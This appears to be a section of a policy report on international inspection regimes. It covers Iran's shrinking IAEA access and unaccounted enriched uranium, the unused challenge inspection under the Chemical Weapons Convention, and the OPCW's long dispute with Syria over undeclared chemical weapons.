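South Africa had strong reasons to want the IAEA to believe it. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the government no longer saw much military use for the bombs. It wanted to end the country's isolation and to trade in nuclear goods. Continuing rumours of hidden uranium made both harder, and South Africa could dispel them only by letting outsiders look. An inspection also carried little risk, because the country had already destroyed what it would once have wanted to hide.

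### Iran's two periods under the additional protocol

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. In 2002 an opposition group exposed an enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz, and the IAEA began to investigate nearly two decades of unreported nuclear work. Under pressure from Britain, France and Germany, Iran signed an additional protocol in December 2003 and began applying it without ratifying it.

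Until February 2006, Iran sent the IAEA wider declarations than its basic agreement required and let inspectors into places the agreement did not cover. These included workshops that made centrifuge parts. Such workshops contain no nuclear material, so routine inspectors had no regular access to them.

Iran sometimes went beyond even the protocol. In 2005 it twice admitted inspectors to Parchin, a military complex where foreign governments suspected weapons work. On the first visit it let them choose one of four areas they had asked about. Their samples showed no nuclear material but revealed little about the buildings they did not enter.

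Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, after the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. It resumed in January 2016 as part of a deal with six powers that limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal also let the IAEA put cameras in centrifuge workshops and monitor enrichment levels continuously.

During this second period, the protocol helped inspectors find evidence that Iran's declarations were incomplete. In 2019 and 2020 they took samples at places Iran had not declared as nuclear sites and found particles of processed uranium. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) dates the agency's current major investigation from 2019. An earlier one ran from 2002 to 2015.

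The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020, Iran's parliament responded with a law ordering the government to end the extra access unless Iran got sanctions relief, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board in June, records that since then Iran has provided no updated declarations under the protocol and inspectors have visited no additional locations. Without the protocol, the agency believes it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

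Iran also stopped following a rule called modified Code 3.1, under which a state must send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The original rule required that information only about six months before nuclear material arrived. Iran acts as if it can suspend compliance, but the IAEA considers the modified rule binding and says Iran cannot change it alone. The agency has received no early designs for several reactors that Iran has publicly announced.

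Openness helped the IAEA confirm South Africa's account, but in Iran it gave the agency evidence that it later used against the country. A government that still has something to hide, or expects no reward for admitting it, therefore has good reason to end voluntary access once inspectors start finding evidence.

### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors cannot stay beside every container of uranium, so between visits they rely on seals, cameras and other instruments to show that nobody has moved or changed the material. An unbroken record gives them "continuity of knowledge". If they weigh a cylinder in March and find its seal intact in June, they can still rely on the March measurement.

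Iran's voluntary monitoring broke down in stages. Under a temporary arrangement in February 2021, the cameras in the centrifuge workshops continued recording, but Iran kept the recordings and offered to hand them over only if it got relief from sanctions. It never handed them over. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras, so the IAEA would have no recordings from those places to recover for the period that followed, even if relations improved.

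The effect of a gap in monitoring depends on what inspectors were watching. If they knew that a store contained 400 kilograms of uranium and later find the same amount there, they can start a new record from that day. They may not learn where the uranium was in the meantime, but they will know that none is missing. A gap in monitoring production is much harder to repair. If a workshop made centrifuges for two years without cameras, inspectors can count the centrifuges that Iran shows them, but they have no earlier total to compare with the count, so they could not tell whether Iran had sent 500 to an undeclared site.

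Inspectors could try to estimate Iran's total number of centrifuges from purchases of materials, workers' accounts and company records, much as they did for South Africa's enrichment plant. But that gives them only a range, and it relies heavily on documents from the state whose honesty they are checking. In 2026 the IAEA still could not provide any information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory because it had lacked access to the workshops since February 2021.

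### The uranium the IAEA can no longer locate

For four years after Iran stopped applying the protocol, until June 2025, the IAEA could still inspect the country's declared nuclear sites. It could therefore keep measuring the enriched uranium, even though it had lost track of centrifuge production.

On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over the undeclared material and sites. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant, its fourth, at Isfahan. It agreed to an immediate inspection, which the agency scheduled for 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

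The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks started. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, of which the agency had verified 432.9 kilograms. It estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operation. At 60% enrichment, the 440.9 kilograms would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, over ten times the IAEA's yardstick for one bomb. This uranium would need further enrichment to reach the usual weapons grade, but most of the enrichment work is already done.

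The IAEA does not know how much of this uranium still exists, what form it is in or where it is. Some may be under rubble or in tunnels, and Iran may have moved some. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that, as the bombing began, Iran told the agency it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them in due time.

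The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), from late February, describes satellite images of regular vehicle traffic near a tunnel entrance at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Such vehicles could be delivering cement or removing uranium. The images also showed activity at the bombed plants at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not confirm its purpose without going there.

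If inspectors returned and found the full stock, they could largely close this gap. But if they found 350 kilograms, they would have to judge whether the bombing had destroyed or buried the other 90 or Iran had hidden it. Iran could point to a collapsed tunnel that might take years to excavate. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect within a month if a bomb's worth has gone missing. By the end of July 2025, the agency was already telling Iran that verification was overdue.

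By November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the exact location of the new plant at Isfahan or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has told the agency only that the plant was "subjected to" military attacks. Iran has declared the plant, but inspectors cannot check even the basic facts of the declaration.

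### From some access to almost none

Iran still allowed some inspections after June 2025. Inspectors returned to its nuclear power plant at Bushehr in late August. On 9 September the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. In October and November, inspectors visited Bushehr three times and made seven visits to four sites in Tehran.

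On 20 November, the Board demanded fuller information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Iran still admitted inspectors to some undamaged facilities. By 27 February 2026, they had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The other was a power station in early construction, with no nuclear material on site. They had not entered any of the bombed facilities.

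The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped all its inspections in the country. The next inspection was at Bushehr on 1–3 June. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September, but *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they went nowhere else in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

The IAEA halted the inspections in February because of the war, whereas Iran has refused access to the bombed sites. Responsibility differs between the two cases, but the agency loses information in both. In June 2026 it could no longer confirm that nobody was separating plutonium at Iran's research facilities, although in December it could still do so for two of them.

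### Iran's reasons for refusing access

Iran has given several reasons for limiting cooperation, starting with the attacks. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's 2025 law suspending cooperation cited safety concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the bombing. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while the threats continued, and that ending the threats would allow further cooperation. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued in November that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect.

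Iran also fears that inspections will help its enemies choose targets. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports Iran's statement that information from inspectors could reach the United States, a member of the Board, and help it plan attacks. Iran cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information about the Iranian nuclear programme.

This concern is serious because an accurate inspection report would show where the surviving uranium is, and the country that bombed Iran twice would read it. South Africa faced no comparable risk when it opened its former weapons sites. Managed access would not solve the problem, since Iran's most sensitive secret may be the uranium's location, which inspectors need to know to check the material.

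But fear of attack doesn't fully explain Iran's limits on access. Iran closed the centrifuge workshops to inspectors more than four years before the bombing (although an explosion that it blamed on sabotage had damaged one of them in 2020), and the dispute over undeclared sites began even earlier. Iran has also attached political conditions to access. In June 2026 a senior Iranian diplomat said access to the bombed sites would have to wait for a final agreement with Washington and an end to all sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

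The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but says Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement or make cooperation depend on the removal of threats. It has offered to discuss ways of inspecting the bombed sites that take account of Iran's security, and to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany cite the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason currently prevents inspectors from returning. The four governments are not neutral, since the United States took part in the bombing, but the IAEA has also been asking for access.

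### A legal right without entry

Iran now treats its compulsory safeguards much like voluntary ones. CFJC Today reported that in November 2025 Iran told the IAEA that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council. Inspectors have since entered only the places Iran chose to open. The agency learned far more in South Africa, although its legal position at the former bomb workshops there was weaker than its position in Iran.

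The legal duty still has consequences. Unlike China's failure to report its civil plutonium, Iran's refusal prevents the agency from concluding that declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, and the agency has said so publicly. After 2021 it could not confirm that Iran's declarations were complete. Since June 2025 it has not been able to confirm that the declarations about most of the enriched uranium are correct.

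The Board can also report a breach to the Security Council. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran, the first such referral in 20 years. The 2006 referral eventually led to sanctions but also prompted Iran to stop applying the additional protocol. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any measure.

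Grossi has meanwhile continued to negotiate. In his report of 13 November, he encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA was asking for a small part of the access that Iran's safeguards agreement, which took effect 52 years earlier, already guarantees.

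## Chemical weapons: the challenge inspection nobody has requested

Iran keeps IAEA inspectors out of places they have a legal right to enter. Chemical weapons inspectors have an even broader right of entry, but no government has ever asked them to use it.

Access under the Chemical Weapons Convention is compulsory. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows any member to request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory or under that member's control, even if it is not a declared site or a chemical plant. The accused state "shall permit" the inspection, even if it disputes the evidence.

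The convention took effect in April 1997. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that by July 2025 no member had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use of chemical weapons, which is a separate procedure. No request had come to light by late November 2026 either. At that month's annual conference, the OPCW's head spoke of requests for clarification about Sudan, a milder step than a challenge inspection under the same article of the convention. A first challenge would be hard to keep secret, because the request goes immediately to the 41 governments on the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing committee.

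### From request to report

Part X of the convention's Verification Annex sets out the procedure almost hour by hour. The table lists the main time limits from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. "Arrival" means when the team reaches its point of entry into the country, usually an airport.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW's Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receiving it |
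| The Council may vote to stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| The accused state learns of the request and the site | At least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
| The host accepts the proposed perimeter or offers another | 24 hours after arrival |
| The team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival (24 at a declared facility) |
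| The host gives access inside the perimeter | 108 hours after arrival |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |
| The team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after its return |
| The host sees a draft of the final report | 20 days after the inspection |
| The team submits the final report | 30 days after the inspection |

The accuser sends its request to the Director-General and the Council at the same time. It must name the point of entry, describe the size and type of the site, identify the provisions it thinks the other state has broken, and supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the accused state has to be told, but must then mark the site on a diagram with coordinates, to the nearest second if possible (a second of latitude is about 30 metres).

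The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The Council has 41 seats, so a block needs 31 votes, and any 11 members can let the inspection go ahead by voting against the block or not voting. If both parties sit on the Council, nine others are enough, because the two parties cannot vote. This reverses the rule in most international bodies, where a government needs a majority before anything happens.

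No inspector may be a national of the accusing state or the host state. When the team lands, the host can accept the perimeter that the accuser drew or propose a different one, which must enclose all of the original. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's perimeter becomes the official one, but the host must also give access inside the accuser's perimeter.

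A host that uses all the time it is allowed can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site until 108 hours after they land. If it was given the minimum notice, that is five days after it was notified. For the first 24 hours after notification, the host does not have to record what leaves the site. For up to another 24 hours, the only record may be the host's traffic logs, photographs or videos. After that, the inspectors watch the exits themselves and can check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. A day is long enough to drive away documents and a few drums, but probably not to dismantle a production line. While the inspectors wait, they can take air, soil and effluent samples in a 50-metre-wide strip around the perimeter.

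Inside, managed access applies. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it may take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches and may protect national security. It can cover equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a set number of buildings of their choice. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists and their breakdown products. If the host withholds access to anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing prohibited is going on there.

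The accuser may send an observer, who can advise the inspectors and keep in touch with an embassy but sees only what the host permits. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal. The report must also assess how much access and cooperation the team received, so a state that stalled for five days could not easily present a report with no findings as evidence of compliance. The Council then considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right. If it finds abuse, it must consider charging the accuser for some of the cost.

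### What an accuser has to reveal

In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it. Iran denied this, and the United States never requested an inspection (Tucker, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2002). The US government did not object to challenge inspections in principle. In January 2002 John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that they might in some cases be the most appropriate way to settle such concerns.

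A state can accuse another in public without giving an address or a source, but a challenge request must include an address and at least some evidence, and the OPCW passes the request to the accused state. Tucker's report includes an invented case that 28 experts worked through in Washington in May 2002. In that case, the suspicion was based on a doctor's conversation with a worker at a chemical plant, an intercepted telephone call in which two managers argued about shortages of raw materials, and infrared images of unusual work at night. If the accuser put all of this in its request, the accused state could look for the worker, warn the managers not to use the telephone, and move the work to daylight hours. The accuser could leave out the most revealing details, since the treaty requires only "appropriate" information, but a request with less evidence is easier to call frivolous.

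Tucker lists protecting intelligence among the considerations that shape any request, and this concern may well have kept the United States from requesting an inspection in Iran. Alternatively, American officials may have believed Iran had a programme but been unable to name a building where inspectors would find it. Outsiders cannot easily tell these explanations apart, because in both cases the government keeps making general accusations.

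### The risk of finding nothing

Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find evidence as plain as filled munitions. They might instead find a pattern of discrepancies that strongly suggested a violation but would be easier to dispute. Some violations would leave very little evidence. Chlorine, for example, becomes a chemical weapon under the convention when someone intends to use it as one, and the same cylinder may have a lawful use in water treatment. If inspectors found nothing, the accuser would have come close to publicly clearing the accused state, even though 84 hours at one site cannot show that a whole country is complying.

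The poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020 illustrates the difficulty. He collapsed on a flight from Siberia and was soon moved to a Berlin hospital, where the OPCW took samples at Germany's request. The samples contained a nerve agent similar to the Novichok group, which Soviet chemists had developed. On 5 October 2021, 45 members of the convention put formal questions to Russia under Article IX, paragraph 2, which allows ten days for an answer. Russia replied within days, largely with questions of its own to European governments. The 45 members considered their questions unanswered but did not request a challenge inspection.

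They could have named a site, since the European Union had already sanctioned a state chemistry institute in Moscow over the poisoning. But the crime was more than a year old by then, and a poisoning takes only a tiny amount of nerve agent, so inspectors might have found little evidence. The agent in Navalny's samples was also not on the convention's lists of chemicals. Under managed access, Russia could have tried to limit sample analysis to listed chemicals, so inspectors might have reached the right laboratory but been unable to test for the agent. In this case, the fear of finding nothing seems enough to explain why they asked questions instead of requesting an inspection.

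Britain had also avoided requesting a challenge inspection after the Novichok attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury in March 2018. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that Britain ran a criminal investigation, asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison, and demanded explanations from Russia without following Article IX procedures. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian programme but never formally pursued it at the OPCW. Most of the physical evidence was in England, where Britain could invite inspectors without anyone else's permission. An inspection in Russia would have put Britain's strong case about the attack at risk to pursue a weaker one about the programme.

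### Retaliation and powerful friends

Any member can answer a challenge with one of its own. Tucker lists a retaliatory inspection among the risks a government would weigh, and the Cuban case shows how uneven this risk can be. Cuba accused the United States of breaking the convention at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which is on Cuban soil. Article IX covers places under a member's control as well as its own territory, so Cuba had the right to request an inspection of the base, and the United States could not have taken part in a Council vote on whether to block it. Cuba did not request one. It had reason to expect an American challenge in return, along with other kinds of pressure from a far stronger neighbour. It may also have doubted that inspectors would find anything, and an inspection that found nothing would have weakened its accusation.

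Russia and Ukraine have less reason to fear upsetting each other, yet neither has requested a challenge inspection. Russia regularly accuses Ukraine of using toxic substances and expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, according to *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. Ukraine's allies make the same accusation against Russia. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from March 2026, the UK government accuses Russia of using toxic chemicals across the front line and backs OPCW technical help for Ukrainian investigators. Both sides evidently prefer to show experts evidence they have already gathered than to get inspectors into the other's military sites. The side requesting a challenge inspection would have less control over what the inspectors found, and its opponent could request one in return.

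A state that complies with the convention may have less to fear from retaliation than it thinks. After four years of trial inspections at British government facilities, a Foreign Office official told the Washington workshop that staff could give inspectors some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if they prepared the site carefully.

An accused state's allies can seldom stop a challenge inspection, because they would need 31 votes, but they can stop the Council from acting on the result. Trapp explains that the Council's other substantive decisions require two-thirds of all members, or 28 of the 41. Fourteen governments can therefore prevent the Council from finding that a state broke the convention, even if inspectors have reported that it did. If the case goes to the UN Security Council, a single ally with a veto can block action.

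Syria had this protection from Russia. After Syria joined the convention in 2013, reports continued that it was using chemical weapons. Uzumcu (2024), the OPCW's Director-General at the time, recalled in a speech that a challenge inspection would have been the normal response but that "no member country was willing to do it". The Director-General has no power to start one, so Uzumcu created a fact-finding mission, which needed Syria's agreement. When a later investigation by the OPCW and the UN blamed the Syrian armed forces for some of the attacks, the Executive Council received two contradictory draft decisions, one sponsored by Russia and Iran, and could not agree on either.

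The Syrian case also rules out the Council's power to block an inspection by vote as the main obstacle. In September 2013 the Council ordered the OPCW to inspect any further site that a member identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council kept no power to halt such an inspection, so in that respect members had a stronger right than the challenge inspection gave them, but they never used it either. Trapp suggests that they thought the political risks were too great and worried that a badly executed inspection would damage the procedure itself. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) took up the idea of a challenge inspection again after the attack on Douma in April 2018, which killed about 43 people, but no government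 requested one.

Avoiding the formal procedure left the fact-finding mission without the challenge inspection rules, which every member had accepted by treaty. Its own rules came from an arrangement with Syria, so critics could dispute its methods and standard of proof as well as its findings.

### The habit of quiet consultation

OPCW members have generally preferred not to accuse one another. Trapp, who worked at the organisation for 13 years, writes that during its first 15 years the Council took nearly all its decisions by consensus and put off those it could not agree on. At the end of 1999, almost a third of members had not sent in the initial declarations the convention required. The OPCW treated such lapses as shortcomings in implementation, avoided the term "non-compliance", and sent people to help. When the United States and Russia were about to miss the final April 2012 deadline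 for destroying their chemical weapons, members spent more than a year negotiating a response. The decision they adopted used the word "compliance" twice, both times in the preamble.

This approach worked fairly well for late paperwork and slow destruction of weapons because the states involved had admitted the problem. It is less suited to a state that denies having a weapon.

Under Article IX, members "should, whenever possible" first try to resolve their doubts by exchanging information. A government can put questions to another member directly or through the Council, which has 24 hours to forward them. Either way, the answer is due within ten days. If the questioner finds an answer given through the Council inadequate, it can ask for a further one, and the Council may have the Director-General assemble experts to examine the available information. The questioner can then ask for a special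 session of the Council and, if its doubts remain after 60 days, of all the members. A government can request a challenge inspection at any time without taking any of these steps, but they let it appear to act while avoiding most of the risks of requesting one. By March 2026 Russia faced questions submitted through the Council too, and Britain was still demanding a comprehensive response.

Governments did the same over Sudan in 2026. The Washington Post reported that videos, documents and text messages it had obtained indicated that the Sudanese authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons, tested chlorine bombs and listed targets. In July, the United States argued that Sudan's own committee of inquiry could not replace an OPCW investigation, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Sudan rejected the American remarks, but Asharq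 Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that it also said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW and denied that the committee was ever meant as a replacement.

On 23 November the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference that some members had asked for clarification under Article IX. *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical assistance and that Dallafior appealed to members for information.

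Several of the usual reasons for not requesting an inspection seem weaker in this case. Much of the evidence has already appeared in a newspaper, so a request need not expose many secrets, and Sudan could hardly threaten the United States with a damaging inspection in return. Sudan sits on the Executive Council, but it would have no part in a vote on its own case. It will lose the seat in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026), though this may be ordinary rotation, since Rwanda loses its seat too. Governments still began with questions, which suggests that a preference for consultation is itself a reason they don't request inspections. The war in Sudan is another possible reason, since inspectors would need safe passage to any site. Governments could still request an inspection if Sudan's answers prove unsatisfactory.

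### Routine inspections and rehearsals

By 2019 the OPCW had carried out more than 7,000 inspections, nearly one a day since 1997, none of them a challenge inspection. Its inspectors watched states destroy their declared chemical weapons and visited declared industrial plants. Uzumcu notes that software picks the plants at random, so no government has to accuse another. Automatic triggers could bring the same advantage to AI inspections.

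But these visits mostly test whether declarations are correct. The convention's drafters meant challenge inspections to test whether declarations are complete, by reaching factories that a state had left out. A state that wanted to make weapons would then have to avoid its declared plants, which inspectors visited regularly, and risk a challenge at an undeclared one. In practice, the OPCW has investigated suspected undeclared weapons and chemical attacks through special missions, such as those concerning Syria, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain.

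The OPCW rehearses for challenge inspections. By 2002 eight countries, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and the United States, had held trial inspections, some with OPCW staff taking part. British trials suggested that inspectors should follow paper trails, look for anomalies and avoid letting the use of equipment dominate the mission. Hosts should admit when they do not know an answer and should not be too eager to please, because unusual helpfulness made the inspectors suspicious.

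These trials involved teams of about ten people. A large military or industrial site might need many more. The experts in Washington explored what could go wrong with a hypothetical case in which the OPCW wanted to send 30 inspectors, but each available flight had only ten free seats.

The OPCW still trains inspectors for challenge inspections. In the year to July 2025, 13 inspectors trained on complex challenge and alleged-use scenarios in Slovakia with real chemical warfare agents. Others took courses in interviewing and diplomatic negotiation, which would help a team negotiate the perimeter of a site. But inspectors can normally serve at most seven years, so several generations of them have trained for a challenge inspection and left without taking part in one. The OPCW was recently allowed to rehire some of them.

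The OPCW cannot rehearse the members' part in a challenge inspection. A challenge request must name the point of entry where the inspection team will arrive, and many of the time limits run from that arrival. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated any points of entry. Only three-quarters of members let inspectors in without a visa or had issued or promised the two-year, multiple-entry visas that the convention calls for. For 107 members, the OPCW had no record of which radio frequencies its teams could use. These are legal duties, but neglecting them has mattered little so far because no team has had to land at 12 hours' notice.

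### Whether an unused right still deters

Supporters of the challenge inspection can argue that it works even if nobody requests one. Bolton called it a deterrent to would-be violators. A government thinking of building a secret nerve agent plant must consider that another member might find out and send inspectors within days. That may persuade it not to build the plant, leaving nothing to inspect. On this view, the absence of requests does not show that the mechanism has failed.

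Tucker reported in 2002 that some officials and analysts already expected the procedure to lose all political credibility, and with it the power to deter, unless someone used it soon. Deterrence depends on the chance that somebody will request an inspection as well as on what inspectors might find. Suppose a government thinks inspectors would have an even chance of exposing its plant. If it also thinks there is a one in five chance of a request, it would put the risk of exposure at 10%. If decades without a request persuade it that the chance is one in a hundred, its estimate falls to 0.5%, even though the treaty and the inspectors have not changed.

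Governments have had plenty of suspicions, so the absence of requests does not mean that deterrence has left them with no cause to make one. The OPCW's fact-finding mission established that chemical weapons had been used in Syria in 20 instances after the country joined, and the later investigation blamed the Syrian armed forces for several attacks. Libya joined in 2004, and after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011 the new authorities declared chemical weapons that his government had concealed from the OPCW. In both countries, the possibility of a challenge inspection did not prevent a serious violation.

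Despite these cases, the right to request a challenge inspection may still deter some governments. Syria was fighting a civil war with a powerful ally's support, and Libya was hiding old weapons, which take up much less room than a factory. A government at peace, with more to lose and no such ally, might be more cautious. The right may also discourage governments from building large, permanent plants but do little to deter the use of a few cylinders of chlorine.

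Using the procedure would not necessarily restore its force either. Uzumcu admits that the fact-finding mission in Syria did not stop the attacks, although he believes they would have been worse without it. Investigators were already publishing findings, but the Syrian government could still doubt that much would follow from them, and a challenge inspection would not have removed that doubt.

The number of requests cannot settle the argument, since it would be zero whether or not the threat of a challenge inspection deterred anyone. The internal records of a weapons programme would be better evidence. If planners had kept production small, or designed a plant so that workers could clear it within five days, the right to request an inspection would have shaped their behaviour without anyone invoking it. If they discussed satellites, defectors and air strikes but never a challenge inspection,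 it probably had not. Diplomatic archives could also show whether a government ever privately threatened another with a challenge and got an explanation or a corrected declaration in return, a success that would not appear in the OPCW's statistics.

The first real request would also provide evidence. If several other states amended their declarations afterwards, that would suggest they had previously discounted the threat of inspection. For now, the most promising source may be Syria, where Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and officials who ran the chemical programme have less reason to keep quiet about what they feared.

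## Syria: what negotiated access found and missed

Bashar al-Assad's government reported on Syria's chemical weapons to the OPCW for eleven years, and inspectors doubted its account for most of that time. The inspectors had treaty rights, but in practice they negotiated over which experts could come, where they could go and when. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government has since opened archives and suspected sites, so outsiders can now compare part of what Syria told the inspectors with what was there.

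### The weapons Syria gave up

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. US intelligence put the death toll above 1,000, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under Russian and American pressure, Syria then agreed to surrender its chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, and its membership took effect a month later.

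Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. They were shipped out of the country in 2014 and destroyed at plants abroad and on a specially equipped American ship. The OPCW's monthly report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) confirms that none of those chemicals remain and that Syria destroyed all 27 production facilities it had declared.

This was a considerable achievement in the middle of a civil war, because the Syrian army could no longer use anything that had been removed. The OPCW had confirmed only that Syria had given up what it declared. In July 2014 the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, went further and said the deal had removed all of Syria's chemical weapons.

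### Twelve years of questions

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team, a small group of technical experts, to find out whether Syria had declared everything. The team met Syrian officials in rounds of consultations, asked for documents, interviewed people who had worked on the weapons programme, and took samples at sites. When the evidence did not fit the declaration, the team opened an "outstanding issue". Syria could then offer an explanation or amend its declaration, and the team would check the new version.

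Samples were the hardest evidence for officials to explain away. Nerve agents break down into other chemicals, some of which can remain in soil or on equipment for years. But a trace shows only that the agent was once there. It doesn't show whether a laboratory made a few grams or a factory made several tonnes, or where the rest went. To learn that, the team needed production records and honest witnesses, and the government controlled access to most of them.

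*Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), published by Al-Bab, a website on Arab politics, reports that by September 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times and 20 issues were still open. It attributes the amendments to investigators' discoveries, which suggests that the government mostly admitted what inspectors could already prove. In late 2024 Italy told the OPCW's members that the latest missions had found evidence of chemical agents Syria had never declared. The OPCW has raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven. It said in May 2026 that the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

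Syria could also slow the work by deciding who came. From spring 2021 it refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. The OPCW would not hold the next full round of consultations without that expert, so the round was repeatedly delayed. In 2023 the OPCW sent smaller teams for limited work. Accepting the refusal would have let Syria exclude the inspector who knew the case best, but insisting on the expert meant the whole team lost access.

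Evidence also disappeared. One open issue concerned al-Nasiriyah 1, an underground site that Syria had declared as a former production facility. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had hit the site a month earlier and destroyed two chlorine cylinders from a 2018 attack on Douma. Inspectors had last seen those cylinders at a different site and had told Syria not to move them.

Even when the OPCW's Executive Council ordered inspections directly, inspectors got less access than it had specified. In November 2016 the Council decided that inspectors should go twice a year to Barzah, a military research centre near Damascus, with "unfettered access" to every building and room. According to Greengarden, the OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 that the first inspection would begin ten days later. Shortly before the team was due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement on security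 grounds. Inspectors got in on 25 February, 37 days after the original notice, but did not see all areas of the site. They found nothing suspicious on that visit or the next, in November 2017. On a third, in late 2018, they detected a chemical on the convention's lists, which Syria never explained to the OPCW's satisfaction.

The assessment team could not find the missing weapons, but year after year it reported that Syria's declaration could not be considered accurate and complete, which gave other governments grounds to act. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, identify the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, and settle every open issue. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended its vote and other rights. For the next three and a half years, Assad's government accepted the suspension rather than answer the outstanding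 questions.

### Evidence the government did not control

Separate OPCW teams investigated chemical attacks. The fact-finding mission, which began in 2014, established whether someone had used chemicals as weapons but did not name the attacker. A joint investigation with the United Nations named attackers from 2015 until late 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the OPCW's members created their own Investigation and Identification Team to name those responsible for attacks that the joint investigation had not covered.

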